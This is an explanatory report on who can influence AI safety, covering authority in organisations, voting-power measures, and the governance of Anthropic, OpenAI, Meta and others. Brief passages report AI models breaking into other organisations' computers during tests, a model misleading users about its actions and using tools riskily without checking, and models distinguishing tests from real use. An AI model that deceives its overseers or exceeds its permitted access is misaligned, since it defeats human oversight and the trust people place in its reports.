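# Which people are positioned to influence AI safety

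## What does it mean for a person to influence AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse includes a fraudster using a chatbot to write malicious software, or a novice using one to get laboratory instructions for a biological weapon. An accident is a failure of the system itself, such as writing faulty code that an engineer trusts and installs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems were not yet capable of this. There have been less serious warnings since then. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI had broken into other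 organisations' computers during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models of its time. A model is a program that has learned from data, and ChatGPT is a product OpenAI built from several models. What counts as "frontier" changes with the state of the art, as the think tank Third Way points out, so a model can lose the label within months. Lawmakers need a more stable definition. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

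Few companies can afford to build a leading AI system. Bengio and colleagues estimate that gathering the data, staff and chips from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The workforce is also small. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 6,600 positions in total in 2025. Even fewer people have a say in how carefully each company proceeds, so it makes sense to ask about individuals as well as companies and governments.

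### The decisions on which safety depends

No single decision makes a model safe. People make choices at every stage of its life, some of them inside the company and some far away from it:

- Whether and when to train a larger model. The initial training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so somebody has to commit to it well in advance.
- What tests to run. Companies check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Choosing good tests has become harder, because models now more often tell a test from real use, and a danger can slip through.
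- When to release the model, and with what safeguards. A filter that blocks harmful requests is one such safeguard. If the company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them afterwards.
- How to divide compute, which means the chips and data-centre capacity for training and running models, between safety work and everything else.
- What to disclose. Companies have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves, and outsiders know least about the models that a company uses only internally.
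- What the law requires. SB 53, for example, obliges frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.
- Which safety research to fund. Methods for testing, monitoring and controlling AI cost money to develop, and somebody has to choose among them.

A company makes several of these choices in its safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but leaves much of the content to them. The company defines the threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone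 who drafts the framework, or can get it amended, therefore influences several of these decisions.

### Influence as a difference

A person's influence on AI safety is the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them. Political scientists have long thought about power similarly. Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 (quoted on the website Who Rules America) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do things B otherwise wouldn't.

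The key word is "otherwise", which calls for a comparison with what would have happened without the person. AI researchers already make this kind of comparison for models. They define marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, but no such experiment is possible for a person's influence.

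On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how far the model behaves as people intend). In an essay that WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes, he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The length of the delay is known, but measuring his influence would require knowing whether training would have started on time with someone else in charge, which nobody can test. It would also require knowing what Anthropic's staff achieve in the extra weeks and what competitors do meanwhile, since race pressure (the incentive to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may get ahead) can offset part of the gain.

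Fame and job titles are therefore poor guides. They show who stood near a decision, which is a different matter from who changed it.

### Formal authority and informal influence

Formal authority is the legal or contractual right to make or block a decision. Informal influence is the ability to change a decision that someone else has the right to make.

Both played a part when OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before it had aimed to release it. Its own researchers had found in testing that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and occasionally continued a task without checking, even when that meant using outside tools in risky ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* summarises an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons. The researchers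 who ran the tests presumably had no authority to cancel a product, but without their findings, whoever did would have had much less reason to cancel this one.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They use information to explain why people with the right to decide let others do so. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose.

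In their model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate investigates them. With probability *E*, the boss learns enough to judge the projects and picks the one she likes best. Otherwise she learns nothing. If the subordinate has learned the facts, which happens with probability *e*, she approves his proposal because choosing blindly might turn out worse. So the subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

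Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chief executive has time to form her own view of one release in five, and that her testing team knows the facts nine times out of ten. The team then in effect decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the releases, though she has the right to overrule it every time. The outcome is worse for her when the team chooses. The option she would pick herself is worth *B* to her, while the team's favourite is worth on average only α*B*, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If their interests differ sharply, she has good reason to stop trusting the team's proposals, and it then loses its influence over the releases.

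Aghion and Tirole also find that control shifts from a boss to subordinates when the boss has too much to supervise, has to decide in a hurry, or shares the right to intervene with several others. Their analysis is about organisations in general, but a frontier AI company could easily have overloaded executives and urgent deadlines.

Information is only one source of informal influence. A valued engineer can threaten to resign, and an investor can withhold funding. Critics can make a choice look shameful in public, which takes little effort and sometimes works.

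### Pivotal and replaceable people

A person is pivotal when changing their choice would change the result, if everyone else's choices stayed the same. If five neighbours vote three to two to put a lift in their building, each of the three is pivotal, because any one of them could have reversed the outcome by switching sides. If all five vote for the lift, none of them is pivotal, because it would still have won if any one of them had switched.

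Replaceability is the extent to which someone else in the same position would have done the same thing. A bus driver's work is necessary, for example, but she has almost no influence on where the bus goes, because if she called in sick, a relief driver would take the same route at the same time.

A person can be both pivotal and replaceable. Suppose one of the three neighbours had been about to sell her flat to a buyer who wanted the lift just as much. Her vote settled the matter, but the buyer's vote would have settled it the same way. An architect who had no vote but persuaded two of the neighbours may have mattered more than anyone who voted. The same applies to a director's vote on a company board or an engineer's place on a safety team, so any serious comparison of people has to estimate who would have held each position instead.

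### Which people can reach which decisions

Wehner's post, which he published on a forum in September 2025, is one existing classification of the routes. He sorts fifteen "levers" into four groups:

- Direct work: join a company, build something it can use, or collaborate with it.
- Governance: regulate the companies, sue them, or set standards for them.
- Better decisions: convince people inside with evidence, spread ideas that reach them, or change what society expects of them.
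- Economic pressure: invest in the companies, sell to them, buy from them, shape their market, change whom they can hire, or insure them.

Wehner acknowledges that he had thought about the subject for one day, did not analyse how effective any lever is, and expected important gaps in the governance part. His list is also written from the point of view of someone trying to influence a company, so people who already run a company appear mostly as competitors of another. It leaves out approaches that don't go through the companies, such as making society better able to absorb the shocks that AI causes.

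*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers research that starts with the actors, then examines what levers each has, and then how others might influence them. The table follows that order for six kinds of people. The last column matches Wehner's levers to these groups only roughly, because many levers are open to more than one group.

| People | Decisions they can touch | Channel | Levers on Wehner's list |
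|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, chief executives and directors | Training, tests, release, division of compute, disclosure | Formal authority within the company | Shape the market; set standards |
| Investors and suppliers | Scale and timing of training; sometimes who sits on the board | Conditions on money, chips and data-centre capacity | Invest; sell; insure |
| Staff | Tests, safeguards, the evidence behind a release | Expertise, internal argument, resignation, disclosure of wrongdoing | Join; convince; change whom companies can hire |
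| Officials and judges | Legal duties, disclosure, safety conditions on government contracts | Laws, enforcement, court rulings, purchasing | Regulate; set standards; buy; rule on lawsuits |
| Funders | Which safety research goes ahead, and who enters the field | Grants and salaries | Pay others to build, collaborate or train |
| Outside scientists and campaigners | Tests, safeguards and disclosure; legal duties at one remove | Published evidence, independent evaluation, lawsuits, public pressure | Build; collaborate; sue; convince; spread ideas; change expectations |

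The table has no row for ordinary customers. They can take their money elsewhere, but one customer rarely changes anything alone, and Wehner notes that boycotts are much less common in AI safety than in environmentalism or animal rights.

One person can also belong in more than one row. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of AI models by government agencies or by organisations they license. He has formal authority over his own company's training schedule, but to change the law he depends on persuasion like any other campaigner, though with far better access than most.

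### Safer or less safe

A person can have a large influence on AI safety and still make it worse, as an executive does by talking a legislature out of a useful safety rule. Officials need advice from people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the companies that the rules would bind. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that this can lead to regulatory capture, in which industry influence on policymakers produces policy that goes against the public interest.

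People often disagree about whether a particular influence makes AI safer or more dangerous. Amodei calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. On that view, a careful company at the frontier improves safety. Someone who believes that nobody should be building such systems yet will see the same company as part of the danger, and its six-week delay as only a small reduction in that danger. The same disagreement applies to individual careers. Wehner thinks that people who join a frontier company can have a lot of impact because they are close to the decisions, but that they may also speed up the development of dangerous systems and be corrupted by money and power.

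People also disagree, along different lines, about publishing model weights. Publication lets researchers with small budgets study and adapt a capable model, which can help them find its faults. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. Whether a director who votes to publish has made AI safer depends on how important one considers each effect. Bengio and colleagues describe both effects but make no recommendation.

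## Who has the final say inside the leading AI companies?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive and staff decide almost everything else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how this works at Anthropic, where executives and staff decide how to train, release, price and moderate the company's model, Claude, and the board supervises them. Shareholders don't vote on whether a model is safe enough to release, but they elect the directors who choose the person who decides that.

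Who has the final say matters most when a company's leaders disagree, and a chief executive can release models for years without a director objecting. If a director thinks a model is dangerous and the chief executive wants to release it anyway, the outcome depends on who can replace whom, how quickly, and whether the staff would accept it. The leading companies have set up these powers very differently.

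### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to would-be investors, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous product can point to that purpose. Whether they keep their seats afterwards depends on votes, and Anthropic has divided those among five classes of share. The table draws on Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

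| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the founders | One per share on general matters, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
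| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class F is an extreme kind of supervoting share, a share whose portion of the votes far exceeds its portion of the company's value. Founders elsewhere often hold shares with ten votes each and gradually lose control as they sell them. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that Class F's number of votes adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the general vote. If the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes, the one Class F share carries about 1,004. If Anthropic issues enough new stock to double the Class A votes, Class F rises to about 2,008. The founders can therefore give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to, and keep their majority.

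The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president and the chair of its board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and a simple majority normally decides, although some decisions need more. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore normally command 50.1% of the votes, but Dario Amodei can't do so alone. Protos also notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

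The founders also own Class A shares, which each can vote as they please. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. The seven holdings total about 11%, so the founders have roughly 61% of the general vote if they all agree.

Class F starts to lapse once the LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it after a further 450 days, or about a year and a half in total. Class A holders then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board then becomes staggered, with only some seats up for election each year, so an investor who bought most of the shares would need time to change it.

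### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that holds Anthropic's single Class T share, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders have no vote on those four. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust does not vote on general shareholder matters.

If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't order anyone to stop. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, and in 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. The trustees would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, who form a majority of the board, which can overrule or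 replace the chief executive. If one of the four refused, the trustees could remove that director and elect someone more willing. The model might well be released before any of this took effect.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, more bluntly describes the trust as a body that can block important decisions. The two accounts are consistent if the trust blocks decisions through directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), examines the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, as it stood shortly before the listing. Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes the notice was meant to let the trust's directors step in.

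The trust's majority also depends on its seats being filled. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, so the trust had no majority on ordinary questions during those months. In a tie, the chief executive had the casting vote, provided he had no conflict of interest.

Even a full board might not get to consider a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework left the decision to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework, who then only had to share it with the board and the trustees.

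### Who can overrule or remove the trust

Critics doubted the trust long before the listing. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not published the terms. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Another post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, examined a clause that lets the company and long-standing stockholders go to court to enforce the trust's rules. Its author had worried that the clause was a loophole, but was relieved when an independent person replied that such clauses are normal in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules. The author had not verified this.

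The certificate protects the trust well. In loops's reading, nobody can convert the Class T share into ordinary stock unless the trust and large majorities of several share classes all agree. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October. Reports before the listing gave the necessary majority as 85%, but loops gives no such figure, so it's safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

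After a close reading of the prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (the form number of the prospectus) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares presumably matter most here, since those shares carry votes only on particular protections. Stokel-Walker, by contrast, describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree. Both can be right, because the founders and employees are separate parties on paper, but the employees work for the founders and might well side with them in a dispute with four part-time trustees.

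While Anthropic's founders remain, they control the general vote and, with the staff's support, can get around the trust. Once enough of them have left and Class F has lapsed, the trust will still have the right to choose most of the board, and no one else will have a comparable block. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### What one founder's vote is worth

Vote share is a poor guide to power. Class A holders have 49.9% of Anthropic's general vote but cannot win any vote with it. Political scientists and lawyers have devised better measures, which count how often a voter's choice would change the result.

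The Banzhaf measure of a voter's power is the fraction of the other voters' possible vote combinations in which that voter decides the outcome, treating each combination as equally likely. A founder at Anthropic votes alongside six others, who can each vote yes or no, giving 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A proposal needs four of the seven votes to pass, so the founder's vote matters only when exactly three of the other six vote yes. There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, so the founder decides the outcome in 20/64 = 31.25% of combinations.

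Shapley and Shubik's measure is instead based on the order in which the founders back a proposal, with every order equally likely. The pivotal founder is the one whose support turns a losing group into a winning one, which here is always the fourth. Each of the seven is equally likely to be fourth, so each scores 1/7, or about 14.3%. These scores always add up to 100%, which makes them useful for dividing up a fixed amount of power. The Banzhaf scores here add up to almost 219%, because several founders can be pivotal at once, as all four on the winning side are in a four-to-three vote.

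Ordinary shareholders score zero on both measures as long as the LLC casts its share as one block, because the founders' 50.1% decides the vote however the other 49.9% is cast. This is as true for a pension fund with 5% of the company as for someone with a single share, and Anthropic warns investors about it in the prospectus.

There is one way back in. When the founders can't produce a majority, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes, provided enough of those shareholders take part. Seven people who all vote yes or no can't tie, but six can. Suppose one founder left and the other six voted at random. They would split three to three in 20 cases out of 64, and the Class A holders would then decide. Their power as a group would rise from nothing to almost a third because one person had resigned. (The founders' own shares would still make up over a fifth of the Class A vote.)

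The weakness of these figures is that they treat each vote as a coin toss, when real people form alliances. If, purely for illustration, the two Amodeis always voted the same way, the pair would be pivotal in 20 of the 32 combinations of the other five votes, or 62.5%. Each of the other founders would drop from 31.25% to 25%, without any change in the rules. The board's empty seat also raised the chief executive's score to 62.5%, twice what any director has on a full board of seven, because a casting vote on a board of six works like a second vote.

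Neither measure counts persuasion. A respected scientist who changes two founders' minds scores zero because she has no vote. The measures also leave out who supplies the facts, which is the source of real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. Directors hear about an AI model's test results largely from management, so a chief executive can shape their votes by choosing what goes into the briefing. Both measures also apply only to decisions that are put to a vote, and most safety decisions are not.

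### Meta, SpaceX, Alphabet and two Chinese developers

The next table shows who can choose most of each company's directors. The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from their 2025 filings. The figures for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, come from a filing with the US communications regulator made before SpaceX listed its shares in 2026. The figure for DeepSeek is an estimate from Chinese company records in early 2025.

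| Company | Who can choose most of the board | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T share |
| OpenAI | The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Right to appoint and remove every director |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes, from roughly 13% of the shares |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% of votes, from 42% of the equity |
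| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Slightly more than half of the votes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% of the company |
| Alibaba | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers | Right to nominate a majority, subject to shareholders' approval |

At Meta, Zuckerberg has the votes to elect the directors, chairs the board, and is the chief executive whom the board supervises. He scores 100% on both measures of voting power, and everybody else scores zero. Directors can argue with him or resign, and they are legally required to act in the company's interests, but he has the votes to replace them. Musk is in much the same position at SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in him, with Anthropic's attempt to spread power among several executives.

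At Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, founders Page and Brin hold a majority of the votes only if they vote together. Neither runs the company day to day. If they disagreed on an important question, either would need other shareholders' support to win. As long as they agree, outside shareholders have no more power than they do at Meta.

DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable reasoning model, grew out of a hedge fund that Liang had co-founded. It began without the usual outside investors, so he did not need special shares to keep control. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, resembles Anthropic on paper because a self-selecting group of partners has special rights over most of the board. But the partners are current and former managers of Alibaba and related companies, whereas Anthropic's trustees are outsiders with no stake in its profits.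 Control over a Chinese company is also more limited, because the authorities can forbid a public chatbot whatever its owner prefers.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Shares and board seats give people formal authority, but that authority doesn't always decide a dispute. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used theirs to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days.

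A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI's business. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped design this arrangement so that OpenAI could resist commercial incentives. Investors had no vote on the board, and Microsoft, by far the largest, had no seat. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who did not. Removing Altman required four votes, and he and Brockman were bound to object, so all four of the other directors had to agree.

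They agreed, and on Friday 17 November they dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. They gave the public almost no detail. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. By Sunday night, after talks about Altman's return had failed, the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

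Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Around 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter came out, and soon more than 700 had. One of them was Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now publicly regretted it.

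The staff had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and nobody had told them what he was supposed to have done. They also held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and his dismissal looked likely to destroy much of that equity's value. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman had to accept an investigation, and he regained his board seat only in March 2024.

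The law firm WilmerHale finished that investigation the same month. It found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, Stokel-Walker writes. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers thought that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't made his removal necessary. They noted that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important people or giving him a chance to respond. Toner was more critical of Altman in a podcast interview two months later, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board had the right to supervise him but couldn't rely on the information it needed to do it.

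Altman returned without a court overturning his dismissal. The directors had the legal right to fire him, but they had no way to make 700 people stay. If those people had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled some model weights, some contracts and a famous name, but its former staff would have been building the same kind of models at Microsoft. Altman had leverage because Microsoft was a credible alternative employer and the staff were willing to move there.

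The crisis shows that a board can vote for a decision and still fail to enforce it, but a board may still be able to stop an AI company from doing something dangerous. These directors took the most drastic step available, against a popular chief executive, without explaining why. A board that delayed a single release and published the test results behind its decision would give the staff much less reason to revolt, and some of them might support it.

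Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, TIME reports. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought that it could. Her view now seems the better one, because four directors elected by the trust are enough to remove a chief executive, as four were at OpenAI. But Anthropic's founders and employees have votes that, on Mowshowitz's reading, let them overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave.

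### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, as its nonprofit is now called. The foundation owns 26% of the equity, which would not normally be enough to control a company, but OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum with California's attorney general that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. On paper, this power is broader than that of Anthropic's trust, which covers four of the seven directors.

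Under the same memorandum, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, or his delegate then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. It can demand changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, which gives it grounds to act if it distrusts those thresholds.

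OpenAI's committee can stop a model without dismissing anyone. This is an improvement on 2023, when the directors' main power was dismissal, and using it threatened to destroy the company. OpenAI's arrangement is also clearer than Anthropic's, in which the outsiders have to work through directors whose role in releases is unclear.

The foundation's directors may find these powers hard to use because many of them also sit on the commercial company's board. Altman had a seat on both when the new structure began. A foundation director who wanted to punish the company's board for recklessness might have to vote to remove herself. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law who spoke to Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she also thinks directors with both roles will find it hard "not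 to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders can't easily tell how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who joined in September 2026, also sits only on that board, but he attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Kolter can therefore halt a release without answering for the effect on the company's sales. He still depends on the company's staff for most of what he knows about the model.

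### Founders or shareholders?

Founders of AI companies often defend their special votes by arguing that shareholders might otherwise punish decisions made for safety. A company that holds back a model for two months for safety reasons loses revenue, and an impatient investor could try to replace the directors who allowed it. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it may take decisions against their short-, medium- or even long-term financial interests. Its status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors do this, but without Class F, a hostile majority of shareholders could still vote out any director it had the right to elect.

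Investors don't seem to have suffered much from such arrangements so far. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This correlation doesn't measure safety, and it probably overstates the benefit of special shares to investors, since the companies that investors want most are the ones that can insist on them.

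The argument doesn't hold when shareholders want more caution than the founder does. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety on its platforms. According to the Straits Times, activist shareholders had tried for years to raise these issues at annual meetings, and Meta had resisted them. Zuckerberg's votes protected him from that pressure. Supervoting shares give their holders more power to do what they want, so if founders become careless, the carelessness is harder to correct.

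Secure voting control also doesn't free founders from the pressure to race competitors. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But founders with that control can act on their doubts more easily than a chief executive who could lose his job, and Anthropic did delay a training run less than two weeks after listing.

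Critics also object that control rests with very few people. Four founders can settle any ordinary question that comes before Anthropic's shareholders. Its defenders can reply that one person has that power at Meta and SpaceX, and that a founder who loses his judgement at Anthropic has six colleagues who can outvote him. That is worth something, though perhaps less than it seems, because the seven left OpenAI together and some have known each other for more than a decade. Two are siblings, and most of the others hold senior jobs in a company that Dario Amodei runs, including chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect. To outvote him, they would have to turn against their boss and old friend, though people sometimes do that, as Sutskever did.

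Outsiders can't vote the founders out of the LLC. The trust is meant to make up for this. It can appoint a majority of directors who would dismiss Amodei as chief executive, though the founders would still control the general vote. How reliable this safeguard is depends on the trustees, and Frazier calls the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thinks could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

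Their expertise is a separate worry. Lichtenberg lists the four who were in place in October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve.
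- Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

None of the current trustees made a career in AI safety research. Anthropic lists AI safety among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, and the early trust included one such person, Christiano, who now sits on the foundation board at OpenAI. Mowshowitz calls today's trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

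The choice is defensible. The trustees' job is to pick directors and notice when a company has strayed from its mission, and a former central banker knows a lot about institutions under pressure. Stubbs can read a technical report, and all of them can ask specialists for advice. They are also less likely than AI researchers to have friends, former employers or old quarrels in the industry.

But the hard cases will probably depend on technical evidence. Executives might tell the trustees that a worrying test result came from a flaw in the test, and they might be right. Trustees who can't judge this for themselves will have to trust either the executives or an adviser they may have only a few days to choose.

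## How much can investors and suppliers steer the companies?

Founders who control most of the votes still need other people's money and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet pay for their data centres out of profits, so they depend on outsiders who can ask for something in return. An investor can attach conditions to a funding round, take a seat on the board, write approval rights into a contract, or refuse to pay for the next round. A supplier of chips or cloud capacity (rented computing power) can also decide whom to serve first when supplies are short. Outsiders have changed AI companies a good deal in these ways, but there are few cases of one making a model safer.

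### SoftBank's deadline

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its business by the end of the year. SoftBank wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Until the deal, OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn. The earliest backers could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

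OpenAI finished its restructuring two months before the deadline. Nolan (2025) reported on 28 October, in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, that the commercial arm had become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit had stayed in control. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so SoftBank can't take credit for that part of the outcome.

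SoftBank's condition didn't cover testing or releasing models, but it did affect safety because the profit caps, now gone, were meant to weaken the profit motive in a company that might one day build extremely powerful AI. But OpenAI also needed the two attorneys general to accept its new structure, and California's attorney general obtained written powers for the safety committee as part of the settlement. SoftBank's deadline therefore gave officials an opportunity to ask for a safety measure that SoftBank hadn't requested.

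### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and held about 27% of it after the 2025 reorganisation, a stake then worth about $135 billion. Later funding rounds have presumably diluted that percentage. Microsoft does not choose OpenAI's directors. It obtained a non-voting observer's seat on the board after the crisis of November 2023, but gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Nobody has reported a safety decision that the observer changed.

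Microsoft got far more from its contract. One term, the AGI clause, let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. The two companies defined this as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The clause was a safeguard of sorts, because it let a nonprofit keep its most powerful invention away from its largest investor. In October 2025 the companies weakened the clause by requiring an independent panel to verify any claim to have reached AGI and by letting Microsoft keep its access until 2032 even then.

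The October agreement also shows how far a supplier's rights can extend. In its announcement, OpenAI said it could now release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. A commercial contract had apparently restricted the release of model weights, one of the few safety decisions that nobody can reverse. The restriction can't have been absolute, since OpenAI had published the weights of two models that August.

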